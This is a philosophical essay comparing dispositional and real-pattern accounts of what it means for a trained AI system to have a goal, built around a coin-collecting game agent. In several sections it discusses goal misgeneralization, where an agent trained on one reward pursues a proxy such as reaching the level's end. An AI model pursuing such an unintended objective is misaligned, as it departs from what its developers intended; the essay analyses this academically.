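# Machine goals as dispositional profiles and as real patterns: a comparison

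## What it means to say that a trained system has a goal

A goal is what a system is trying to bring about. People ascribe goals to one another, a little less confidently to animals, and increasingly to machines. They say that a chess program is trying to win, or that a delivery robot is trying to get to the door. Philosophers mostly discuss goals as desires, which they class with beliefs as propositional attitudes. These are states directed at a proposition, such as that it will rain or that the game ends in a win. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats goals as the machine counterpart of desires. One advantage of the word "goal" is that people can use it without taking a view on machine minds, which are highly controversial. A thermostat can plausibly aim at a room temperature of 70 degrees, and few people would conclude that it has a mind.

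An AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, but philosophers have no agreed theory of either state. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. Theories of desire are hardly more settled, since philosophers tend to explain belief and desire together. Two of the candidate theories, one based on dispositions and the other on patterns in behaviour, allow that a trained machine can really have a goal even if nothing inside it explicitly represents that goal.

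### How training leaves the goal open

Engineers rarely write a goal into a modern AI system. They build a policy, which is a function that takes the system's current input, such as the pixels on a screen, and returns an action or a probability for each available action. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s. A neural network computes this function, and what it computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next.

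Training adjusts the weights. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward, a number that a program calculates from what happens, such as 10 for touching a coin and 0 for everything else. The policy starts out acting more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm changes the weights slightly so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable. When engineers train on examples instead, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly towards reproducing the example outputs. Either way, the result is a large collection of numbers, and nobody wrote "get the coin" anywhere in it. The reward is not part of the policy either, so engineers can switch it off after training and the system will go on acting as it did before.

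Anyone who wants to know a trained system's goal has to infer it, and the reward is not a safe guide. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent trained on a reward may instead pursue a proxy, something that happened to go along with the reward during training. They therefore distinguish the intended objective (what the engineers rewarded) from the behavioural objective (what the agent appears to pursue). They compare this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who mostly care more about food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants.

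Some systems carry a written goal. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses the characters of a simulated town called Smallville, where a language model plans each character's day using a text record of that character's memories and aims. One record included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character went round town inviting every resident and asking what they would like to do there. Anyone who opens the file can read this goal. But the sentence would have no effect if the language model ignored it, so even here the character's conduct is a large part of what makes the sentence a goal. And the language model got its own weights from training, so the question of what it means for a trained system to have a goal arises again for the model itself.

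The coin agent, a simplified version of one that Langosco and colleagues trained on the video game CoinRun, illustrates the puzzle. Suppose engineers train an agent on 1,000 levels of a simple game. The agent starts each level at the left and has to get past pits and enemies to a coin, which is always at the far end. Touching the coin earns the reward and finishes the level. After training, the agent reaches the coin in 950 levels and dies or gets stuck in the other 50. Is it trying to get the coin or to reach the far end?

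Even a complete training record couldn't settle whether the agent's goal is the coin or the end of the level. R₁ is a reward of 10 for touching the coin, and R₂ is a reward of 10 for reaching the end. The coin is at the end of all 1,000 training levels, so R₁ and R₂ are equal for anything the agent could do there. If the engineers had used R₂ instead of R₁, with the same starting weights and the same random choices during training, the algorithm would have made the same adjustments and produced an agent with identical weights. The choice of reward therefore can't determine which goal this agent has, unless the engineers' thoughts can give identical agents different goals.

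A different kind of level would distinguish the two candidates. The 1,000 levels come from a training distribution, which is the range of inputs a system receives in training and how often each kind appears. A distribution shift is a change to kinds of input that were rare or absent in training. A level with the coin halfway along is a distribution shift, while a new level with the coin in its usual place is not. When the coin is halfway along, an agent that is after the coin should go to it, and an agent that is after the end should run past it, as the real CoinRun agent generally did.

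### Two outer positions

Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* offers two comparisons for what kind of fact makes it true that a person has a certain belief, and both carry over to goals. We can compare having the belief to having caught a certain virus, which is a fact about what is inside her that an observer can only guess at from the symptoms. Or we can compare it to having style or talent, which nobody expects to find by looking inside her.

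On the strongest reading of the virus comparison, a goal is a discrete inner representation that stands for the thing aimed at and drives the system towards it. The model for this position is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking goes on in an inner "language of thought". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report his three conditions for a psychological theory that posits beliefs and desires: it must postulate states that have a content, so that one can ask whether what they represent is so; the states must have causal powers; and the common-sense generalisations about belief and desire must be largely true of them. Behaviour still matters on this view, because a representation that had no effects would not be a goal for Fodor either. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of inner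 representations and dispositions to act.

On this view, researchers would answer the question about the coin agent by searching its network. They would look for a pattern of activity that stands for the coin (or for the end of the level), then alter it and see whether the agent changes course. One advantage is that the search could in principle settle the question without anyone having to move a coin. Such a pattern would also explain why so many different runs, jumps and detours serve one aim.

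The drawback of this view is that if the search finds nothing, the agent never had a goal, despite its 950 arrivals, and people who found it natural to say that it was trying to get somewhere were mistaken. Some philosophers would accept that. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that the inference from orderly behaviour to an orderly inner text is too quick, because many small processes can add up to an order that none of them represents. For example, the design of a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles that are not written anywhere in the bird.

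At the opposite extreme is the view that goal talk is only a convenient fiction. On this view, the coin agent is a mechanism that turns pixels into button presses, and nothing in it makes it true or false that it is trying to get somewhere. Saying so is just convenient, like saying that a kettle is taking its time. Dennett places the philosopher Richard Rorty close to this extreme, as someone for whom the pattern of belief exists only in the eyes of the beholders.

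List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, responds to a version of this objection, which holds that an AI system is really just a mechanism and that calling it an agent is a useful heuristic. He replies that one description does not make another false. A computer is a physical device with electricity flowing through its chips, but it also runs software, and no software engineer could do without the second description. If being "just a mechanism" ruled out goals, people could not have them either, since a human body is also a biophysical system in which signals pass from cell to cell.

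This seems right as far as it goes, but someone who thinks goals are a useful fiction can accept that there are two levels of description and still ask why the higher one should count as true and not merely as useful. The answer depends on whether a description's success needs to be explained by something in the world that the description gets right. List thinks it does, and compares the case with gravity, where the fact that it explains so much is evidence that it exists. Dennett draws a contrast with astrology, whose followers also find a rich system of patterns in events. People have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has done so by betting on them.

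### The middle ground

On the dispositional account, to have a goal is to have a suitable set of dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Other versions include more than outward action. Eric Schwitzgebel's, for example, also includes dispositions to think and feel.

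On the pattern account, which descends from Dennett's *Real Patterns*, a goal is a pattern in a system's behaviour that an observer can see by treating the system as a rational agent. The goal is real if doing so gives a more compact description of the behaviour than a list would.

Both accounts are middle positions, for the same reason. On either one, the sentence "the coin agent is trying to reach the end" can be true or false, so someone who says it may be wrong about the agent and not just out of step with a convention. This separates both accounts from the fiction view. Neither account requires a stored sentence or any other particular inner structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the two views "representationally lightweight", and they add that on a theory like Stalnaker's even a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs, provided that it responded to changes in its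 surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. The inside of the system still matters on both accounts, since the weights produce every jump the coin agent makes, but no separate part of the network has to represent the goal.

### Three ways to predict a system

The pattern account relies on Dennett's earlier idea of the intentional stance. A stance is a strategy for predicting what something will do, and the intentional stance is one of three. Someone taking the physical stance makes predictions from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance ignores most of the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a page of course notes, gives the example of a clockwork clock. Someone could predict that it will show five o'clock in a quarter of an hour from the physics of its parts, or from the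 fact that it is a clock.

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Predicting the coin agent's behavior this way is quick. It can see a pit ahead and is trying to get to the far side of the level, so it will jump.

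Someone taking the physical stance could predict the same jump from the voltages in the computer's chips, but only with an enormous amount of calculation. The design stance is harder to apply. The engineers designed the training procedure, and anyone with a computer can calculate the agent's next move from the weights, but the engineers may have little idea how the weights produce that move. They do know the agent's purpose, but a person who predicts from that purpose alone will expect the agent to go to the coin wherever it lies, and whether the agent will do so is the question at issue.

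Dennett describes the choice among the stances as a trade between reliability and computation. Physical predictions override design predictions, and design predictions override intentional ones, but the more reliable stances usually require too much computation to use. The intentional prediction that the coin agent will arrive takes little computation and is wrong in 50 of 1,000 training levels, which is a good trade for many purposes. It is wrong in the same 50 levels whichever of the two goals the predictor attributes to the agent.

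Philosophers also disagree about how much weight the intentional stance should carry. Dennett sometimes defines an agent as anything whose behaviour can be usefully and extensively predicted from this stance, with no deeper question about whether it is an agent. List finds this definition too dependent on the interpreter. He treats successful prediction from the stance as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. The pattern account is closer to Dennett's view, since it holds that having a goal consists in the pattern. A dispositionalist can follow List and use the intentional stance to discover dispositions that exist independently of it.

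Whether that difference matters much depends on four questions about the coin agent. Did it still have its goal in the 50 levels where it failed, and how many failures would it take before we could no longer ascribe that goal to it? If the engineers deleted the agent before anyone moved a coin, could it have had a goal that its actual behaviour never revealed? If "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit its training behaviour equally well, what makes one of them its goal, and must there be an answer? When someone puts the coin halfway along a level, what should a supporter of each account expect the agent to do?

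## Goals as dispositional profiles

Solubility is a disposition that salt has even while it sits in a jar, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the general form of a disposition: if condition C holds, object O will probably enter state S. The event that brings about C, such as putting the salt in water, is the trigger, and O's entering S, such as the salt's dissolving, is the manifestation. For a dispositionalist, the coin agent's goal is a collection of facts about what the agent would do if certain conditions held.

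Some dispositions are tendencies and others are only capacities. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) gives the example of someone who has the capacity to spend time smoothing over tensions in a marriage but no tendency to do it. The coin agent has the capacity to touch a coin halfway along a level, since it can run and jump. But it may not have the tendency, and wanting the coin seems to require that tendency.

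### Stalnaker's formula

The shortest version of the account is Stalnaker's 1984 definition of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quote the definition of belief that he pairs with it. To believe that P, where P is some state of affairs, is to be disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true.

In this formula, to desire something is to be disposed to do what would get it if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. Suppose an agent that wants a coin mistakes a painting of one on a wall for the real thing and runs to the wall. This doesn't get it a coin, but it would if the agent's belief were true, so the agent still counts as wanting one. The formula explains belief and desire in terms of each other, but Schwitzgebel points out that this apparent circularity is a problem only for someone who hopes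 to replace all talk of beliefs and desires with talk of something else.

Stalnaker's formula is less helpful with mixed cases. Suppose the coin agent would go to a coin halfway along in 60 levels out of 100 and run past it in the other 40. The formula sets no threshold for how strong a tendency has to be to count as a desire. It also covers only action, while people usually expect someone who wants something to have certain thoughts and feelings too.

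### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel holds that having an attitude is mainly a matter of having a dispositional profile that matches the stereotype for that attitude closely enough and in the right respects. He adds that some attitudes have further conditions. For example, nobody can know something that is false, however much she acts and feels like a person who knows it.

A stereotype in this sense is a cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic of the attitude, even if they had never thought about it before. Few people have considered what a nerdish love of squids involves, but most could say straight away that it would include pictures of squids on the wall and an interest in squid news. By default, Schwitzgebel lets well-educated English speakers judge what belongs to the stereotype, but he allows narrower groups for new or specialised attitudes. For the coin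 agent, the right judges are presumably people who know how video games work.

A stereotype includes several kinds of disposition. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, Schwitzgebel (2024) describes a father who wants his daughter to do well in school. The father has behavioural dispositions to encourage her and not to interfere with her homework. He has a phenomenal disposition, one that concerns conscious experience, to feel disappointed if she fails. He is also disposed to make plans for her education and to reject desires that conflict with it, such as a desire that she drop out to work in fashion. Schwitzgebel calls these last dispositions cognitive because they lead to further mental states.

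None of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient on its own. A father who never feels anxious about his daughter's grades may still want her to do well. Whether he does depends roughly on how many of the stereotypical dispositions he has and how central they are. Schwitzgebel compares wanting something to having a personality trait such as extraversion. Being an extravert is just being sufficiently disposed to enjoy parties, make friends easily and so on.

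How closely the stereotype has to be matched depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether they were refugees, warriors or native Americans. If the question is how she will do in a quiz on dates, it seems fine to say that she believes they landed there in 1620. In a conversation about European settlement, saying so would be misleading. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but different parts of the stereotype matter in each.

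All the dispositions also hold only ceteris paribus, that is, when other things are equal or normal. The father won't encourage his daughter to do her homework if the house is on fire. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's character Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but not say so because speaking would set off a bomb. Since the bomb excuses his silence, the silence is no evidence against the belief.

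The danger is that a dispositionalist could excuse any failure. Schwitzgebel admits that no rule separates excused failures from unexcused ones, but he suggests two things to consider. One is how likely the failure makes other failures. If Joe sincerely denies having any beer, and there is no misunderstanding, he will probably depart from the stereotype in many other ways, and it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. The other is how much we care about the circumstances in which the disposition fails. A game crash would excuse the coin agent's failure to reach the coin. If the agent ran past coins in plain view in level after level, with nothing in its way, it would be hard to find an excuse.

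### Surface and depth

Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it identifies an attitude with a pattern in surface phenomena. A deep account identifies the attitude with something that explains the pattern. On a superficial account of cats, for example, a cat is anything with enough of the observable features of cats, such as fur, four legs and a habit of chasing small animals. A deep account might also require a certain evolutionary history. A perfect copy of a cat that formed by chance from loose matter would be a cat on the first account but not on the second.

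For Schwitzgebel, the "surface" of a mind includes a person's outward behaviour, what she is disposed to feel, and what conclusions she is disposed to draw. It does not include the mechanisms that produce these.

Schwitzgebel's main argument for leaving out internal structure is a story about aliens from Beta Hydri who seem to value molybdenum over gold. They readily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds, and daydream about the praise they will get for bringing home a load of molybdenum. Nobody on Earth knows anything about their biology. Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary people would still say, correctly, that the BetaHydrians value molybdenum over gold, even if they turned out to be made entirely of balsa wood.

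He also imagines the reverse case, in which a brain scan finds a stored sentence in Andi's head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her they were six. Schwitzgebel says that she doesn't believe the sentence, despite the scan. By the same reasoning, if researchers found a pattern of activity in the coin agent's network that stood for the coin, but the agent ignored coins everywhere except at the far end, the discovery would not show that it wanted the coin.

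In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) says that a dispositionalist can accept that a stored representation explains why someone acts as she does, while denying that having an attitude consists in storing that representation. He also doubts that minds store simple contents like "there's beer in the fridge", and he compares the likely complexity of the brain to the almost uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems.

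### In-between cases

If having an attitude means matching a stereotype, some people will match only part of it. Schwitzgebel describes Alfred, a regional manager who owes some of his success to favours from an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred sincerely tells his wife that he is grateful. He would react with gratitude if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but if Bertie looked sleek and confident, Alfred would feel resentful and wish that he had risen without help. He has all these dispositions at once, even while he is busy with a client and not thinking about Bertie.

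Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is "kind of" grateful. On this view, once someone has described how Alfred would react in each situation, there is nothing left to find out about whether he is grateful. "Kind of" doesn't mean that Alfred is 60 per cent sure of his gratitude, or that a true answer is hidden in his head. Why he has such a mixture of dispositions is a separate question.

Goals can be in-between in the same way. Schwitzgebel's example is a dieter who feels an urge to eat a chocolate cake but also looks away from it and plans how to avoid it. Similarly, a trained agent might go to any coin within a few steps of its path but never turn back for one it has passed. The facts don't support a simple yes or no to whether this agent "really" wants coins, so it would be more useful to say when it goes for them and when it doesn't.

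### A profile for the coin agent

We can make the idea of a match more concrete with a small profile for "wants the coin". The weights and scoring rule are only illustrative, since Schwitzgebel gives no formula and leaves the judgement to whoever is ascribing the attitude. A higher weight means the disposition is more central to the stereotype.

| Condition | What an agent that wants the coin would do | Weight | How often the coin agent would do it |
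|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is at the far end | Go there | 1 | 0.95 |
| The coin is somewhere else | Follow it | 3 | Unknown |
| There is no coin | Not head for the far end | 2 | Unknown |
| Something blocks the usual route | Find another way to the coin | 2 | 0.80 |

Going to the coin in its usual place gets the lowest weight, because many other goals would lead an agent to do the same. Following the coin when it moves gets the highest weight, because it is hard to think of behavior more characteristic of wanting something.

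Training provides data for two of the four rows. The agent reached the coin in 950 of its 1,000 levels, which gives 0.95. Suppose that 100 of those levels had an obstacle across the usual route and that the agent found another way in 80 of them, which gives 0.80. The coin never moved or disappeared during training, so there is no data for the other two.

Let m be the share of levels with a moved coin in which the agent would follow it, and let n be the share of levels without a coin in which it would not head for the end. The score is the weighted average of the four rows:

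score = (1 × 0.95 + 3m + 2n + 2 × 0.80) / 8 = (2.55 + 3m + 2n) / 8

The score is about 0.32 if m and n are both 0, and about 0.94 if they are both 1. A thousand levels of training therefore do not settle whether the agent matches "wants the coin" poorly or very well. The agent's weights determine how it would respond to a moved or missing coin, so it already has the dispositions that m and n measure, but we do not know what they are.

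Someone else could reasonably choose other weights. An engineer who will only use the agent on levels with a coin at the end may give most weight to the first and last rows, and for her purposes the agent fits the profile well enough to count as wanting the coin. A single score also hides which dispositions are missing, so in a mixed case, reporting the four figures separately would be closer to Schwitzgebel's approach. And since stereotypes overlap, an agent that scores well here could also score well for "wants to reach the end".

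### Language models and robots

The table contains only behavioural dispositions. On Schwitzgebel's account, the stereotype for wanting something also includes feelings, such as disappointment at not getting it, and nobody knows whether any machine can have those. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on his view, an AI system without conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer, even if it had all the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions. Presumably, such a system could also at best be a borderline case of having goals.

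Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that accounts like Schwitzgebel's, which include conscious experience, are too demanding. They call these accounts "wide" and prefer "narrow" ones, which leave conscious experience out. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

Phenomenal dispositions help Schwitzgebel account for "weather watchers", creatures imagined by the philosopher Galen Strawson that have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them. An account based only on behaviour has trouble with these creatures, whereas Schwitzgebel can say that they still have the right feelings and thoughts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a narrow account can handle such objections by including cognitive dispositions. This seems right, so the weather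 watchers are not a strong reason to make experience part of what it is to have a goal.

The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems to. Schwitzgebel has suggested we could say that language models believe* things, with the asterisk showing that we aren't assuming they are conscious. Roughly, a model believes* that P if it consistently says P when asked, rarely denies P, and relies on P when it bears on another question. By this standard OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 plausibly believed* that Paris is the capital of France. It stuck to this answer when he suggested Nice, and it used the fact when advising a traveler who wanted to avoid the capital. Its answers about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table were too inconsistent to count as a belief*.

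He expects such talk to become more useful if people put language models into robots, since one robot may have scanned a room that another has never seen, and we will want to keep track of what each knows*. He also expects people to drop the asterisk. Goals* would work the same way. We could say a robot has the goal* of delivering a parcel if it sets off with the parcel, looks for another route when it finds a locked door, and stops once someone has taken the parcel.

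### The case for looking inside

Representationalists, who hold that having a belief or desire consists in standing in the right relation to an inner representation, think the dispositional account leaves out the most important part. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) begin by arguing that in-between cases do not threaten representationalism. For example, someone who is slowly forgetting an old friend's name may be unable to recall it but still able to pick it out of a list. A representationalist can say that her mind still stores the name and that she has partly lost access to it. A representationalist can also say that someone who behaves inconsistently may store contradictory beliefs in separate places and use them on different occasions.

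A dispositionalist can reply that we learn little from "she believes both" until someone adds when each belief guides her, and that adding this amounts to describing her dispositions. But the representationalist's description also includes a claim about the cause, which experiments could test. In-between cases therefore seem to favor neither side. Both sides can describe them, and Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, accept that a representationalist need not give a yes-or-no answer about what someone like this really believes.

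Causation is a harder problem for the dispositionalist. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that fragility alone doesn't break a glass; something also has to hit it. Likewise, they say, a disposition to act produces an action only when a mental event, such as the activation of a representation, sets it off. The dispositionalist could say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. But if that is a brain state, the same belief will correspond to a huge variety of brain states, with nothing in common that would help predict behaviour. If it is something psychological, the natural candidate is a representation, and then the theory no longer seems very dispositionalist.

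Schwitzgebel would be willing to identify each particular attitude with whatever underlies the relevant dispositions in that individual. This works well for a single trained agent, whose weights underlie its dispositions and help to cause its actions, but less well as a general theory. Two agents trained from different starting weights could both want the coin and have almost no weight values in common, so the weights wouldn't explain why they behave alike. A dispositionalist may have to accept that "wants the coin" is like "extravert", a label that lets us predict a good deal about those it applies to without identifying any mechanism they share.

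Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from a card-sorting experiment of the 1950s, which bears directly on goals because it concerns what people take their task to be. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference, since the second group has to use a representation with two negations. A dispositionalist can report that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where those dispositions come from.

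Dispositionalists can reply that dispositions may well come from representations. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* argues that what explains a disposition is a separate question from what having the attitude consists in. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this separation. They think we should take the nature of belief from our best explanations of it, so if representations explain the dispositions, beliefs are relations to representations.

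We can find out whether the BetaHydrians value molybdenum without a theory of their brains. Examining a trained agent's internals would still help explain why it has its dispositions and predict which ones it will keep after more training, and the dispositional account is compatible with doing so.

Schwitzgebel also counters by asking what it takes for a system to store a representation. A representationalist could say that the coin agent represents the coin as its goal whenever it has the right dispositions, but then her view is effectively dispositionalism. Or she could commit to a specific inner structure, which she may be wrong about. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, adds that she has to say which of many nearly equivalent representations a person stores. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer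 than nine, but does she store a separate belief that there are fewer than 127? Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this is an empirical question. All else being equal, people should be quicker to confirm what they have stored than what they have to work out. That is a fair answer, but while it offers a way to find out what a mind stores, it doesn't show that the stored items match the beliefs we ordinarily ascribe.

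Moore and Botterill object to the stereotypes themselves. What a person does because of a belief depends on everything else she believes and wants. Most people who think that a cup contains hemlock won't drink from it, but Socrates did. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep, and on a battlefield she may do something else. It is even harder to say what someone is disposed to do because she believes that Napoleon died on St Helena. Moore and Botterill conclude that the vast majority of beliefs have no stereotype at all. The usual examples, like the belief that there is beer in the fridge, seem to have one only because so many people want the same things.

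Schwitzgebel had already answered an older version of this objection, from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. He agrees that nobody can say what a belief disposes a person to do without mentioning her other beliefs and desires. But he isn't trying to eliminate those, so he can include them in the conditionals, such as "if she wants a beer, she will go to the fridge." Moore and Botterill think that for a belief like "it is 6.30 a.m." the list of such conditionals would be hideously complicated. Schwitzgebel could accept that too, since nobody has to write out a stereotype, in his sense, as a list. People can say what someone who believed it was 6.30 would do at an airport, even if they have never considered the case before.

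The objection also has less force against goals than against beliefs. Wanting a coin already favours getting it, whereas the belief that it is 6.30 doesn't favour any action until we add a desire. Beliefs still matter, because an agent that wants the coin but can't tell where it is won't know which way to run. This causes little trouble for the coin agent, since most of its information is on the screen and it has few other aims that could interfere. A language model with the goals of being helpful, honest and brief is closer to the people in Moore and Botterill's examples. Any stereotype for one of its goals would have to take the others into account.

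## Goals as real patterns in behaviour

While dispositionalists start from what a system would do under various conditions, supporters of the pattern account start from a record of behaviour and look for a shorter way to describe it. Dennett set out this idea in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1991, beginning with pictures made of black and white dots.

### Bar codes and bit maps

Each "frame" has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which gives five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The program also made random errors, at different rates in different frames. Frame D is almost perfect, frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, and frame F has so many errors that nobody could tell it from random dots.

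Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. She could send a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits, one per dot. A bit map works for any picture, but a shorter message is often possible. For frame D, she could send "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …", which takes far fewer than 900 bits. For frame F, this method would take slightly more than 900 bits, because she would have to describe the bars and then list so many exceptions that the bars disappeared.

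Dennett bases his test on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the bit map. A series has a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, if someone rewrote a noisy frame as digits in base 16, we would probably see no order in it, but the pattern would still be there.

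How a frame was made doesn't settle which patterns it contains. Dennett thinks a pattern has to be something an observer could in principle pick out, so he resists saying that F contains the bars too, even though the same program produced all six frames.

How much of the noise to describe depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants an exact copy of frame A has to list every exception. Someone who only cares how much noise there is can say "bar code with 25 per cent noise", which fits A and C equally well. Someone who doesn't care about the noise can just say "bar code". We can likewise list the 50 levels the coin agent failed, say that it reaches the coin 95 per cent of the time, or say that it is trying to get the coin.

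### A chess player made of dots

Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life to extend his argument from dots to minds. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is either on or off and has eight neighbours. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and any other cell goes off or stays off. This is the only rule, and anyone who knows the state of the grid at one moment can use it to work out the next.

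Some groups of cells behave in regular ways. A "glider" is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a lot without calculating each cell, although stray debris will sometimes make her predictions wrong. In principle, one could even build a general-purpose computer out of such parts. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10 trillion cells, which would need a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre per cell.

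Dennett then imagines that this computer is playing chess against itself. An observer who guessed this could predict later configurations by working out White's best move and translating it back into cells. She would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly, but she would avoid calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Nothing in the Life world is hidden, yet an observer who didn't know about the chess could watch every cell and learn almost nothing. Engineers who can read every weight in a network may be in a similar position.

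The chess player's goal mainly saves calculation, which is different from the saving in the frames. The starting grid and the rule already give a complete and exact description of everything the machine will do, and that description is far shorter than a list of every cell at every tick. Any version of the test that counts only length therefore has trouble with this example.

### Mild realism

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it. On this view, a goal deserves to be called real because it helps us describe and predict what a system does.

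Dennett calls his position "mild realism" and places it in the middle of a range of five. Fodor, at the realist end, thinks the order we see in behaviour comes from a matching order among sentences in the brain, partly obscured by noise. Dennett made his bar-code frames this way, by printing perfect bars and adding errors. But he also made similar frames by nearly the reverse process. He scattered dots so that they clustered around five evenly spaced lines, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. This produced fairly sharp edges, although the program had no instruction to print a bar. Training could plausibly do something similar, producing an agent that reliably heads for the end of a level without a stored goal. This doesn't refute Fodor, but it shows that his explanation isn't the only one.

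The philosopher Donald Davidson is closer to Dennett. Both think the pattern becomes visible when we interpret someone's behaviour as rational. Davidson compares two equally good interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different numbers. Dennett, however, thinks equally good interpretations can conflict, as when two observers of a woman called Ella disagree about whether she will kill herself.

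Rorty and Paul Churchland are on the other side of Dennett. Rorty comes close to treating beliefs as fictions, and Churchland denies that there are any. Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than the one we describe with beliefs and desires that we will give up the old one. Dennett replies that a more detailed description will predict some of what we now treat as noise, but may take so much work that nobody would want to use it. For a trained agent, the rival would be a description of its network that predicted its behaviour better than any goal did, with a reasonable amount of work. Researchers seem more likely to find such a description for machines than for people, because they can read and alter every weight in a network.

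A critic may object that if the weights produce every action, a goal that is only a pattern has no effects. Dennett thinks this objection defines causation too narrowly. He imagines the same "Free Lunch" sign in restaurant windows in New York and Tokyo. The best way to predict the crowds is to ask how many passers-by will understand the sign, and changing its meaning would make more difference than changing its colour. He concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would still want to know the mechanism, but it is hard to deny that the sign's meaning affects how many people turn up.

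### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle offers a way to weigh a hypothesis against its exceptions. As *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* explains, the best theory of some data is the one that gives the smallest sum of two lengths: the length of the theory, and the length of the data when we encode it with the theory's help. For a goal, this means:

total length = length of the goal hypothesis + length of the exceptions

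The goal passes Dennett's test if this total is less than the length of the raw data.

Suppose we write 1 for each training level in which the coin agent reached the coin and 0 for each level in which it died or got stuck. The raw record takes 1,000 bits. The hypothesis that the agent is trying to get the coin, and is good at it, predicts a 1 every time and is wrong in 50 levels. The simplest way to record these exceptions is to list their level numbers. Each number takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the list takes 500 bits.

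A better code takes less space, because the order of the list doesn't matter. If a proportion p of the entries in a long record are exceptions, the best code for their positions takes about H(p) bits per entry, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.05 this is 0.216 + 0.070, or about 0.286, so the exceptions in 1,000 levels take about 286 bits. If we allow 30 bits to state the goal, enough to pick one from a list of a billion, the total is 316 bits, less than a third of the raw record. The goal "reach the end" would shorten the record just as much.

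Whether a pattern counts as real can depend on the choice of code. If a quarter of the dots in frame A are the wrong colour, listing the 225 exceptions at 10 bits each would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 bits of the bit map. With the better code, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the bars count as a real pattern. This is one reason for Dennett to count descriptions that nobody has thought of.

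However, the calculation for the coin agent doesn't show that the pattern is a goal. The description "about 95 per cent of the entries are 1s" doesn't mention goals, yet it takes fewer than 30 bits to state, and listing the exceptions takes the same 286 bits. A kettle that boiled on 950 of 1,000 attempts would have the same kind of record.

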